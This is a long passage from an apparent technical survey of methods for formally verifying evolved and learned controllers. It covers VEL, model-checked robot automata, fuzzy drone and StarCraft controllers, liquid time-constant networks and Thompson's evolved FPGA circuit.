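If such a failure is a false alarm, training on simulated trajectories cannot fix it, because none of them contains the violation. VEL therefore trains on the verifier's bounds, and its loss is the distance by which the computed reachable set violates the property. For example, if the state should end between −0.05 and 0.05 and the final bounds are −0.04 and 0.08, the loss is 0.03. When the loss reaches zero, the verifier has proved the program correct.

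The verifier does not provide a formula for how the loss depends on the program's constants, so VEL estimates this relationship by running the verifier twice, once with small random changes added to the constants and once with the same changes subtracted. If the first run gives a loss of 0.02 and the second 0.04, VEL moves the constants in the direction of the added changes. Training reduces the loss from both real faults and loose bounds.

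Wang and Zhu obtained a proof for all 14 of their benchmarks. Seven of the initial programs passed immediately, and the other seven needed 2 to 196 seconds of further training and verification. On three benchmarks, the proof covers unlimited time because every trajectory that starts in a certain region returns to it by the end of the period checked, as in the simplified Pong game.

Wang and Zhu also trained small neural networks for the same tasks and gave them to two verifiers, ReachNN* and Verisig. On four of the benchmarks, neither tool completed a proof. Where a tool succeeded, it took between 12 seconds and 25 minutes, whereas checking the final program took under 30 seconds on every benchmark except one. Because the controllers differ, they do not present this as a direct comparison of the tools. The results still show why they chose programs, since VEL has to run the verifier many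 times during training.

VEL replaces each if-then-else with a smooth blend of the two branches. Its proofs are about this blend, so they apply to the deployed program only if the program computes it too. Many of the proofs also cover only a small set of starting states. For the oscillator, each variable starts within a range 0.02 wide.

### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks can also replace evolved formulas, with one network as the controller and another as V. Training reduces violations of the conditions on sampled states, and a solver then checks the conditions over the whole region. Verdier and Mazo mention such work but prefer formulas, which they consider more compact and easier to understand.

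A neural controller that passes the check has the same guarantee as an evolved one, but it is harder to check. The solver has to bound V̇, which is the gradient of one network multiplied by equations of motion that contain the output of another. Verdier and Mazo's definition also requires V to have a continuous gradient. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so such a network could serve as the controller, but could serve as the certificate only under modified conditions.

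A language model could replace the random mutations by writing new programs based on the best ones so far and their scores. These may be more sensible than programs made by swapping branches at random. A controller scored only in simulation has been tested but not proved safe, even if it is short and the model explains it convincingly. If the model also proposes a V and a sound solver confirms the conditions, the proof is as good as the one for the pendulum.

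### Solver time and failed searches

All the evolved controllers in these studies are for plants with two to four state variables, but the solver's formulas can contain more variables. In the 2020 method, a controller that reads the state at intervals needs a timer and a second copy of every state variable to hold the last reading, so a plant with three state variables becomes a problem with seven. For the third-order polynomial system, dReal exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate in a generation. The search stopped because it had no verdicts or counterexamples to use.

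Nonlinear terms also seem to increase the run time. In the runs with a fixed form and continuous readings, the linear system took 4 seconds on average and a motor-driven pendulum took 34 seconds. Verdier and Mazo warn against drawing general conclusions from such figures, because the time also depends on the grammar and the search settings.

A failed search does not show that no solution exists. The grammar may lack a necessary term, the random search may have missed a solution by chance, or the conditions may be stricter than the task requires. For instance, some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a grammar restricted to polynomials cannot produce a Lyapunov function for them.

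On the motor-driven pendulum, with readings every thousandth of a second, the 2020 method found no solution within 200 generations. Verdier and Mazo attribute this to conditions that are too conservative. Their more specialised 2018 method had solved the same benchmark in all ten runs. Seven of the ten runs on the boost converter also failed, even though the other three found a solution.

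## Evolved state machines and fuzzy rules checked after the search

Verdier and Mazo's search succeeds only when a solver has proved a candidate correct. The alternative is to evolve controllers with tests alone and try to prove them correct afterwards. Lukin, Buzdalov and Shalyto (2014), in *Formal Verification of 800 Genetically Constructed Automata Programs*, did this for 800 state machines that had never failed a test. They proved 231 correct and found neither a proof nor a fault for the other 569.

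### A robot that remembers one position

The machines steer a simulated robot across an infinite square grid to a target. Some cells contain obstacles, each of finite size, and the robot has no map. It has access to its own coordinates and the target's, can detect an obstacle only in the cell directly in front of it, and can store one position and direction. If obstacles enclose the target, the robot must report that the target is unreachable.

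Each machine bases its decisions on five yes/no inputs:

- Is the cell in front free?
- Would moving there bring the robot closer to the target?
- Is the robot at the target?
- Is it at the saved position, facing the saved direction?
- Is it closer to the target than the saved position is?

The machine can then move the robot forward, turn it by 90°, save its position, do nothing, or stop with one of two reports, "reached" or "unreachable". Lukin and colleagues list six ways to fail, including hitting an obstacle, moving in a loop and moving away from the target forever. A true report of "unreachable" also counts as a failure if the robot has not visited every cell around the enclosed target, since the report was then only a guess.

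In an earlier study, *Генерация конечных автоматов с помощью генетических алгоритмов для решения задач навигации* ("Generating finite automata with genetic algorithms to solve navigation problems"), Buzdalov (2011) evolved a machine with only three states for targets that are always reachable. The test grids evolved alongside the machines, so gaps in the tests were less likely to let a faulty machine succeed. Buzdalov wrote that one could prove the winning machine correct by analysing its transitions and the robot's paths. Such an analysis is practical for one machine with three states, but very laborious for 800 machines.

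### Why a model checker could not answer the question directly

A model checker needs the property in a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which can describe how a system behaves over time. Lukin and colleagues used linear temporal logic (LTL). A simple LTL formula for the robot would be

G(at target → F "reached")

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires that whenever the robot gets to the target, it reports "reached" then or later. The model checker Spin searches for a run that violates the formula, which here is one where the robot gets to the target and never reports "reached" from then on. If a model with finitely many states has such a run, it also has one that ends in a repeating loop, so Spin only needs to look for violating runs of that form.

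The machines have to work on every grid, and there are infinitely many, so they can't be verified by searching through the states of each grid in turn. Lukin and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with a small model of the robot's surroundings. It records which neighbouring cells contain obstacles, which way the robot is facing, the direction of the target, and how the current position compares with the saved one. When the robot turns, the current state of the model determines exactly what changes. When the robot moves forward, new cells come into view, and the model allows them to be free or occupied in any combination.

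The model is meant to cover every real grid, but it also allows impossible ones, in which the target can move, cells can change after the robot has visited them, and an obstacle can go on forever. Even a perfect machine could follow an endless obstacle without ever reporting, so in this model every machine violates the requirement that the robot eventually report.

Lukin and colleagues got around this in four steps:

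1. Guess how the machines work.
2. Express the guess as LTL formulas that Spin can check in the small model.
3. Prove that any machine that satisfies these formulas solves the task on every real grid.
4. Run Spin on all the machines.

### The guess and the proof

After experimenting with several machines, the researchers guessed that the machines use a known method called BUG-2. In BUG-2, the robot moves towards the target for as long as it can. If an obstacle is in the way and turning does not help, the robot follows its edge and keeps track of the cell closest to the target so far. It leaves the edge when it can head for the target again. If it cannot move towards the target even from the closest cell, the target is unreachable.

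This description shows why the robot must eventually finish. Suppose it starts a detour 7 cells from the target and leaves the obstacle only at a cell closer than that. The next detour then starts at most 6 cells away, the one after that at most 5, and so on, so there can be at most seven detours. Each detour must also end, because real obstacles are finite. The distance at the start of each detour plays much the same role as the function V in Verdier and Mazo's proofs.

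Spin cannot carry out this argument in the small model, because the model has no actual distances and allows endless obstacles. But it can check whether a machine follows the rules the argument depends on, such as leaving an obstacle only at a cell closer than the saved one. People must supply the rest, including the fact that obstacles are finite, so the proof needed a human explanation of how the machines work, even though evolution had produced them without one.

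Lukin and colleagues turned the guess into 31 formulas for robots that go round obstacles clockwise, and a mirrored set for the other direction. They proved one lemma and four theorems, which together show that any machine satisfying the formulas solves the task. They then checked each machine against both sets, which required 1,600 models and took about two days on a 32-core server.

Of the 800 machines, 231 satisfied one of the sets. None satisfied both, which is reassuring because such a machine would have to go round every obstacle in both directions. The other 569 satisfied neither set and seem to use different methods. One uses BUG-1, in which the robot goes all the way round an obstacle, then returns to the closest point and leaves from there. This also works, but it doesn't fit a description of BUG-2. Some of the 569 could still contain faults that the tests missed. Lukin and colleagues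 expect that other guesses would allow proofs for the rest.

For the 231, the closed-loop guarantee covers every grid and unlimited time. It depends on the theorems, which Spin did not check, and on the hand-written model of the surroundings. If that model left out a situation that can occur on a real grid, a faulty machine could pass. The machines were easier to model because a state machine is already in a form that a model checker can use, so a program could translate all 800.

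### What a fuzzy rule is and what evolution tunes

Fuzzy controllers consist of rules written in words, so a verifier can often check them without guessing how they work. For example, in a controller for the strategy video game StarCraft 2, a medical aircraft heals the marine with the highest healing bid. One rule sets a low bid if the marine's health is very high and the marine is not under attack.

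Terms such as "very high" apply to a degree between 0 and 1, which a membership function specifies. Suppose "very high" rises from 0 at a health of 0.75 to 1 at full health, while "high" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. A marine with a health of 0.9 then has very high health to degree 0.6 and high health to degree 0.4. If the rules for these two cases give bids of 0.1 and 0.3, the controller can combine them into a weighted average:

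0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18

In a genetic fuzzy system, a genetic algorithm adjusts the membership functions and the output of each rule. People usually choose the inputs and the number of terms for each. With five terms per input, a system with two inputs needs 25 rules, but one with ten inputs needs almost 10 million for each output. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, avoid this growth with a genetic fuzzy tree, which splits a decision among many small fuzzy systems that feed into one another. They used it for ALPHA, a controller for simulated fighter aircraft with more than 150 inputs. However, a tree can miss interactions between inputs in different branches.

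Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, explain how to turn fuzzy rules into formulas for a solver. If the membership functions are suitably arranged triangles and the controller averages the rules as above, the inputs divide into boxes. Within each box, the output is

u = K₀ + K₁x₁ + K₂x₂ + K₁₂x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and the K's are constants. The controller is therefore like a decision tree with a short formula in each leaf. Their example, which balances a pendulum, has seven terms for each of its two inputs and so 6 × 6 = 36 boxes.

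The SMT solver Z3 proved for all 36 boxes that when the pendulum's angle error and the error's rate of change have the same sign, the controller's torque also has that sign, which pushes the pendulum back. Z3 also found a bad rule that the researchers had deliberately inserted. They then tried to prove stability with a Lyapunov function chosen in advance. The function fell at every point tested in simulation, but Z3 found violations of this condition in two boxes. These violations do not show that the controller is unstable, and they may be harmless. The condition as written requires the function to fall everywhere, but it cannot fall at the upright position, where the pendulum is at rest.

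### Checks on drone controllers

Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017), in *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, checked a fuzzy system that keeps small drones apart. They used JKind, a model checker for systems with infinitely many states, together with Z3. JKind works by *k*-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that whenever it holds for *k* consecutive steps, it also holds for the next.

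Cook and colleagues proved that the avoidance logic always selects the correct action and that the fuzzy controllers always turn the drone in the correct direction. They did not prove that the drones avoid each other. In simulation, the system prevented 99.98% of collisions when it acted only at the last moment, and all of them when another system adjusted the drones' routes earlier.

Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, studied an evolved controller for a drone that has to capture targets without leaving a corridor. Five distance sensors measure how far away the walls are. According to Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), the researchers checked four requirements:

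- At its minimum or maximum speed, the drone never receives a command beyond its capabilities.
- It does not turn when the front sensor shows too little room.
- It turns away from a wall when a side sensor reads less than 50 m.
- It keeps flying level when it is in the middle of a straight corridor.

The controller had navigated the corridor in many simulated scenarios, but the formal check found that it violated several requirements. Research Outreach does not specify which requirements it violated or which solver found the violations, and describes the repairs as future work. Even a controller that met all four requirements might leave the corridor. Whether 50 m is enough depends on the drone's speed and how tightly it can turn, just as the 10 m braking rule depended on the car's speed.

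### Repairing the StarCraft controller

In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) evolved a controller for one battle in StarCraft 2. Six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank face 16 zerglings, fast aliens that attack at close range. The tank's shells also injure friendly soldiers near the target. The genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations with 60 candidates each. Every candidate fought the battle three times and received its worst score, so that one lucky run could not give a poor controller a good score. In the worst of the best candidate's three battles, four marines survived and all the zerglings died.

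This controller has 150 rules, while a single fuzzy system with the same ten inputs and four outputs would need about 39 million. Ernest and colleagues tried a reduced version of the single system with 4.2 million rules, and it performed much worse than the 150-rule controller after the same amount of training.

JKind and Z3 then checked four requirements. All values range from 0 to 1, and the tank fires only if its bid is above 0.5.

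| Requirement | Trained controller | Change |
|---|---|---|
| If a marine's health is above 0.75 and it is not under attack, its healing bid is below 0.25 | Violated, with a bid of 0.3 at full health | Output of one rule changed from "low" to "very low" |
| If another marine is already attacking a target with health below 0.15, the bid to fire at it is below 0.25 | Holds | None |
| If a shell would hit friendly soldiers, the weakest of whom has a health between 0.15 and 0.40, the tank fires only if the shot's effectiveness is at least 0.75 | Violated, with a bid of 0.55 | Lower outputs in the part that rates the safety of a shot |
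| The tank never fires if the shell would hit a friendly unit | Violated in the same state | More manual tuning of the tank's rules |

In each case, Ernest and colleagues used the counterexample to find the rules responsible, edited them by hand and ran the check again until it passed. A fuzzy rule affects the output only where its terms apply to some degree, so changing one rule leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged elsewhere.

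The third requirement does not protect marines whose health is below 0.15. In a test battle, the repaired tank fired at zerglings around a nearly dead marine and killed him, without violating the requirement. The fourth requirement would have prevented this, but the tank that satisfied it lost its test battle. It held its fire while the zerglings killed the marines, and the zerglings then came too close for the tank to hit.

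All four requirements are input-output properties, because Ernest and colleagues did not model the game itself. To prove that some of the marines always survive, they would have to model movement, damage and the time between shots. They expect this to be much harder.

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the fuzzy logic software and genetic algorithm they used. They cannot release the software or the trained controller publicly, so others would find it hard to repeat the proofs. Ernest also headed Psibernetix, which developed ALPHA. The researchers approved the Research Outreach article. Their claims that fuzzy trees are easy to verify therefore need independent confirmation. The failed checks are more credible because the researchers had no commercial reason to exaggerate them.

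### Model checking as a fitness measure

The search can penalise candidates that violate a specification, instead of leaving people to repair the evolved controller. *Optimization with behavioral evaluation and rule base coverage* (2023), a US patent, describes a search that scores candidates partly on whether they comply with formal specifications. The earlier *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking* (Johnson, 2007) scored candidates only on a model checker's results.

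Johnson evolved state machines that control a drinks machine. Each candidate's fitness was the number of requirements it satisfied. The requirements were in computation tree logic (CTL), which can express both what *can* happen and what *must* happen. For example, EF(coffee) means the machine can eventually serve coffee, and AF(coffee) means it will eventually do so on every possible path.

One requirement was that the machine can reset after serving coffee, and another was that it must. This made the search easier because a candidate could gain a point for satisfying the easier requirement before it satisfied the harder one. Johnson also had to rule out trivial solutions. A machine that never serves coffee satisfies the rule "after serving coffee, never serve another", so the formula requires that the machine can serve coffee at least once.

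Each search started with a single-state machine and tried 20 mutations per generation, most of which added something to the machine. For a machine that sells only coffee, 25 of 30 runs satisfied all eight requirements, after an average of 6.5 generations. The other five runs satisfied seven. For a machine that sells coffee for one coin and tea for two, none of the 30 runs satisfied all 17 requirements. The runs satisfied 14 on average, and seven of them satisfied 16.

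A machine that satisfies all the requirements needs no further proof, as long as the requirements are complete and the model of the customer is right. But a yes/no result gives the search little guidance, since a candidate that almost satisfies a requirement scores no better than one that is far from satisfying it. Johnson suggested using counterexamples to measure how close a candidate is to a solution. Tests can provide guidance more easily, for example by measuring how close a robot gets to its target.

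Johnson's earlier experiment, in *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints*, combined tests with a proof. A robot had to follow a moving target while staying to the right of a barrier that could move up to 5 units per step. Simulations measured how closely the robot followed the target, and a separate analysis computed bounds on how far the program could move the robot in one step. The program's fitness tripled if it was guaranteed to move the robot more than 5 units to the right whenever the robot was close to the barrier. A guaranteed movement of 0 to 5 units multiplied fitness by 1.8, which rewarded partial progress.

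After some generations, almost all the programs in the population satisfied the constraint. The best one also scored about 31% higher on following the target than a basic program Johnson had written by hand. The 5-unit threshold came from the barrier's maximum speed, so this input-output property supports a closed-loop guarantee, unlike the requirements for the StarCraft controller.

Johnson argues that checking a program after the search is difficult because people often cannot understand what evolution has produced. The 231 proofs show that such checks are possible when people can recognise the method the program uses. Lukin and colleagues' formulas could also have served as a fitness measure, but each check took almost an hour of processor time, so a search over 100 generations of 50 candidates would have occupied their server for about six days. The measure would also have favoured machines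 that use BUG-2 over correct machines that use other methods, such as the one that uses BUG-1.

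## Graph-structured controllers with few nodes

The state machines that steered the grid robot had only a few states each, so a model checker could examine them all. A neural network can also have a memory, but that memory consists of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. One driving controller has only 19 neurons, but it has such a memory and takes its input from a camera. This makes it much harder to verify than an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons but no memory and only five inputs. Evolved graphs often have neither a memory nor camera input, and existing tools could check many of them.

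### A lane-keeping network modelled on a worm

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to keep a car in its lane. They based the design on the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The network, called a neural circuit policy, has sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Signals pass from each group to the next, and the command neurons also send signals to one another, which creates loops.

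In Hasani's *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), a program wires the network. It connects each sensory neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons, and each connection is equally likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. It then adds inputs to any interneuron that has none. It connects the interneurons to the command neurons in the same way, then adds random connections among the command neurons and from them to the motor neurons. The network's general plan therefore comes from the worm, but its individual connections do not. Training sets the constants so that the network imitates recordings of a human driver.

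Each neuron has a state x, which it updates at short intervals:

x_new = (cx + gr + Σ sⱼEⱼ) / (c + g + Σ sⱼ)

sⱼ = wⱼ σ(γⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ))

The first term in the numerator pulls the neuron towards its current state with strength c, and the second pulls it towards a resting value r with strength g. The sums run over all incoming connections. The connection from neuron j pulls the state towards Eⱼ with strength sⱼ, which depends on that neuron's state xⱼ. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and w, γ and μ are constants of the connection.

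For example, suppose c and g are both 1, r is 0, and a single connection pulls the neuron towards 1. Starting from 0, a signal of strength 2 moves the neuron to 0.5 in one update, which is 75% of the way to its final value of 2/3. A signal of strength 0.5 moves it to 0.2, or 60% of the way to 1/3. A stronger signal makes the neuron respond faster, which is why Hasani calls it a liquid time-constant neuron.

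The formula also makes it simple to prove that the neurons' states stay bounded. If c, g and all the w's are positive, the new state is a weighted average of the old state, the resting value and the E's. A state that starts between the smallest and largest of the resting value and the E's therefore always stays there, whatever the camera input. Some other recurrent networks lack this property, and Hasani had to clip the states of two of them to between −5 and 5 to keep the states from growing indefinitely on the road. The proof only limits the neurons' states and doesn't show that the car stays in its lane.

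### Size and road tests

The 19 neurons are only the control part of the system. Five convolutional layers first detect local patterns in an image, and a further step condenses their output into 32 numbers for the control part. The following table compares the system with three other networks. Two are established designs with memory, LSTM (long short-term memory) and CT-RNN (continuous-time recurrent neural network), and the third is a feedforward network, which has no memory.

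| Network | Parameters in the image layers | Control neurons | Control parameters | Mean squared error on unseen recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 79,420 | 19 | 1,065 | 3.22 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,897 | 3.17 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,273 | 3.43 |
| Feedforward | 5,068,900 in total | | | 4.28 |

The control part of the neural circuit policy has 253 connections with four constants each, which make up 1,012 of its 1,065 parameters. The control part contains about 1.3% of the system's parameters, so a proof about the whole system would mostly have to deal with the image layers. The differences in error mean little because the errors varied widely between the ten rounds of testing, with standard deviations of about 4.

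Hasani also tested the networks in a real car on a private track at 4.47 m/s (16 km/h). Each network drove five laps with normal images and two at each of three levels of added image noise. The neural circuit policy was the least likely to leave the road as the noise increased. The LSTM had the lowest error on the recordings but drove poorly with noisy images, so accuracy on recordings did not reliably predict closed-loop behaviour. The number of laps was small, and even five laps without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that a network leaves the road in fewer than about 45% of laps.

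"Auditable" in the title of Lechner and colleagues' paper refers to measurements of this kind and to analyses of what the neurons do. Hasani mapped which parts of the image influence the steering and measured how abruptly the neurons' states change. *New deep learning models*, a press release from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, presents the networks as an interpretable alternative to black-box systems. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) compares neuron activity in newer 19-neuron networks with the shape of the car's path on the same task, and finds some match in all of them. Such analyses may help an engineer understand a controller, but they do not rule out any failure.

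### Camera images as inputs

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "the intruder is straight ahead and less than 1,800 ft away" as limits on a few inputs. The driving network receives 46,800 numbers, from an image of 200 × 78 pixels with three colour channels. No simple formula separates images of a road bending left from images of one bending right, so it is hard to state what the network should do. Testing every image is also infeasible, because the number of possible images has more than 112,000 digits.

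A verifier could ignore the image layers and check only the control part, which has 32 inputs. But training determined what these inputs represent, and nobody knows which ranges correspond to a left bend. A verifier can check local robustness without knowing this, but a robust network may still steer the wrong way.

One workaround is to train a second network that generates the camera image for any given position of the car. The controller, the image generator and the car's equations of motion then form a closed loop that starts from a few state variables, so an ordinary safety property such as "the car never hits the obstacle" applies again. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies this approach to an emergency braking benchmark with 10,000 cells of starting states. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found violations in the other 3,464, whereas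 an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The verification took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that the earlier method could not decide.

Those results are for greyscale images. With colour images, the method decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all the rest were still waiting for analysis. In both cases, the proof covers only the generated images, so it does not apply to a real camera image that shows a reflection the generator never produces.

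### Unrolling a network with memory

A network with loops can respond differently to the same image depending on earlier inputs. An input-output property for such a network must therefore cover every possible state of its memory as well as every input in the region.

If the property concerns a fixed number of steps, a verifier can unroll the network by making one copy for each step and feeding the memory from each copy into the next. The unrolled network has no loops, so methods for feedforward networks apply, but it can be very large. The driving network processes 30 images per second and updates its 19 neurons six times per image, so one second of driving includes 3,420 neuron updates and 30 passes through the image layers.

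Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that has one memory value, z. At each step, the network receives two new inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

z_new = relu(relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂) + z)

The memory z starts at 0, and the task is to prove that it never exceeds 2. A method that computes bounds finds that the first inner term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so z can grow by at most 1 per step. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, which proves the property for the first two steps but not for the third.

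The true value of z is always 0. Since x₁ is never negative, x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂, so the first term never exceeds the second. The bounds don't reflect this because they are calculated as if the two terms were independent. To avoid this error, Hosseini and colleagues write all the steps as one exact problem for a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. These whole-number variables record whether each ReLU is active.

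The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of possible combinations of ReLU states can grow exponentially. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compute bounds first and use them to determine the states of as many ReLUs as possible. On every standard reinforcement learning task tested, their method was faster than earlier ones, by up to a factor of ten. It requires the controller and its environment to be piecewise linear, so the driving network's smooth functions and divisions would first need piecewise linear approximations.

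### Invariants and extracted automata

Unrolling cannot prove a property for unlimited time. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can settle every such question for networks with memory, but an invariant can settle some of them. In the small example, "z = 0" is an invariant because it is true at the start and, if true at one step, is also true at the next. So z never exceeds 2, however long the network runs.

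Finding an invariant is usually harder than this. Hosseini and colleagues use two searches. The first computes the reachable set forwards until a further step adds no new states. The second starts from every conceivable state and computes where the system could be after each step, until all the remaining possibilities satisfy the property. The first few steps of the system then need a separate check. Either search may reach its step limit without an answer. Hosseini and colleagues state that their framework is the first to verify systems of several such agents against properties with no time limit.

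An engineer can also turn the network into a finite state machine by rounding its memory to a limited set of values and recording which value comes next for each value and input. A model checker can then examine the machine. With three levels for each of 19 neurons, the memory has about 1.2 billion possible values, although the network might use only a small fraction of them. The set of inputs must also be finite, which makes the method unsuitable for raw camera images.

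Marzari and colleagues list a method by Carr and colleagues (2021) that uses finite-state controllers to verify recurrent networks. They classify its guarantee as probabilistic and consider the method only partly ready for use on trained policies. A proof about the extracted state machine does not automatically apply to the original network, and the same is true of decision trees that imitate a network. The proof applies to the controller in the car if the state machine replaces the network, or if the network rounds its memory in the same way.

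### Statistical guarantees for continuous-time networks

The driving network's update formula approximates a differential equation, so one can also study the network in continuous time. GoTube, a program by Gruenbacher and colleagues, encloses the trajectories of such systems in a tube. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube to reduce how often an expert must step in while a controller is learning. It describes GoTube as relying on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the distance between two trajectories can grow.

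Suppose a simulated trajectory ends 0.30 from the centre of the tube, and the distance between nearby trajectories can grow by a factor of at most 5. Then every trajectory that starts within 0.01 of the simulated one ends within 0.35 of the centre. If there are enough simulated trajectories to cover the whole set of starting states, the tube contains every possible trajectory.

GoTube estimates the factor of 5 from samples, with a chosen level of confidence, so there is a small chance that the tube is too narrow. This makes its guarantee statistical, whereas an invariant gives a proof. In return, the method can treat the controller as a black box and handle systems with many variables.

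Some verifiers give sound results for continuous-time networks. Marzari and colleagues list NNV (which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used for ACAS Xu) and ModelVerification.jl, but classify both as tools for checking single decisions. A proof about the differential equation also would not strictly apply to the car, whose computer runs the update formula, so a step-by-step analysis of the controller is closer to what the car does.

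### Evolved graphs

Evolution can choose the connections of a graph as well as its constants. Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, describes three main approaches:

- Cartesian genetic programming numbers the nodes of a graph. Each node applies a function, such as addition or a sine, to inputs or to the outputs of earlier nodes, so the standard form has no loops. Mutation changes the functions and connections. Many nodes may have no effect on the output, and a verifier can ignore them.
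- A tangled program graph consists of teams of small programs. Each program in a team calculates a bid from the current inputs, and the highest bidder either selects an action or passes the decision to another team.
- NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) starts with very small neural networks and adds nodes and connections. Wilson also describes a variant in which all the connections share one weight, so the behaviour depends almost entirely on the wiring.

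These controllers can perform well. In the video game Kung-Fu Master, Cartesian genetic programming scored 57,400, compared with 22,736 for a human player and 40,835 for the next best method. But in Boxing it scored 38.4, about half the 77.3 of the best neural network. In Centipede, a tangled program graph had the highest score. Some evolved controllers are also easy to read. One for a bowling game presses the action button when the player's character is at a certain position, moves down when the ball is launched, and moves up when the ball reaches either of two positions.

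Wilson and colleagues have also used Cartesian genetic programming to steer taxiing aircraft, an application that Wilson calls critical. The paper on this work was still under review in 2023.

Wilson reports scores and readable formulas for these controllers but no formal proofs. Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey covers only neural networks, so it does not show whether such proofs exist. Wilson describes the whole field as not very active, so few such proofs may exist.

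### Checking a graph without loops

Existing verifiers could check many of these graphs. One of the evolved controllers that Wilson presents is for a task called swing-up. It is a formula, which is a simple kind of loop-free graph. With rounded constants, its output is

u = s₄ + 6.61s₃ − s₂ + exp(s₁) if s₃ > −0.757

u = s₄ + 6.61s₃ − s₂ + exp(15.0s₁) otherwise

The variables s₁ to s₄ are measurements of the plant's state. The original program needs only eight operations, including the comparison. Suppose the task is to prove that u is positive whenever s₁ and s₄ are between −0.1 and 0.1, s₂ is between 0.9 and 1, and s₃ is between 0.2 and 0.4. The comparison is always true in this region, so only the first line matters. Adding the smallest values of its terms, and separately the largest, shows that u lies between about 1.1 and 3.0, which proves the property.

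These bounds are exact because each measurement occurs only once in the first line. In a graph, several nodes often use the same value, and simple bounds then become too wide, as they did for x − x. An SMT solver avoids this problem by giving every node its own variable and equation, so the formula grows linearly with the number of nodes. Z3 can handle sums, products and comparisons, and dReal can also handle sines and exponentials. For a loop-free NEAT network with ReLUs, a neural network verifier such as α,β-CROWN would be a natural choice. If evolution has added loops, the verifier would have to unroll the network or find an invariant.

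A small graph can still behave erratically. Another of the formulas in Wilson's slides controls a simulated hopping robot, and its first output is sin(exp(s₈)). If the measurement s₈ rises from 3 to 3.3, exp(s₈) rises from about 20 to 27, which takes the sine through more than a full cycle, so the output takes every value from −1 to 1. A verifier that follows the robot over time would have to allow for all of these values or split the range of s₈ into many small pieces. This matters in practice only if the robot reaches such values of s₈.

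Verdier and Mazo obtained closed-loop proofs for evolved formulas with certificate functions, so such proofs are possible for this kind of controller. For the taxiing aircraft, a proof would have to show that the wheels stay on the taxiway at every permitted speed. This requires a model of tyre grip on wet and dry ground, and that model could be harder to verify than the graph.

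## Evolved circuits with and without a proof

Digital circuits are graphs too, with logic gates as nodes. Evolved circuits do not control vehicles, but they provide the clearest evidence of how evolved designs can differ from engineered ones. One circuit evolved on a physical chip relied on effects that no logic diagram shows. Other evolved circuits do arithmetic, and a solver has proved a limit on their errors for every possible input.

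### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections a computer can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 array of cells. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

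Telling the tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while one period of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

The search started with 50 random bit strings. To score each one, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the output voltage. The score was based on the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts had recorded only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, and they failed because, as in Johnson's experiments, a yes/no measure gave the search too little guidance.

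After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right except for rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson continued to generation 5,000 without seeing further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds.

### Cells that matter without a connection

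Thompson tested which cells the final circuit needed by holding the outputs of more and more cells at a constant 0 or 1 and checking whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells. A few of these had no path of wires to the circuit's output. One had an output that was not connected to anything, yet holding that output constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

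A logic-level model represents each cell as a function that outputs 0 or 1 and can influence other cells only through wires. In this model, a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it, so a solver would prove that holding the cell constant changes nothing. On the actual chip, holding it constant does change the circuit's behavior. The model also leaves out the exact delays and the voltages between 0 and 1, which are the circuit's only means of measuring time.

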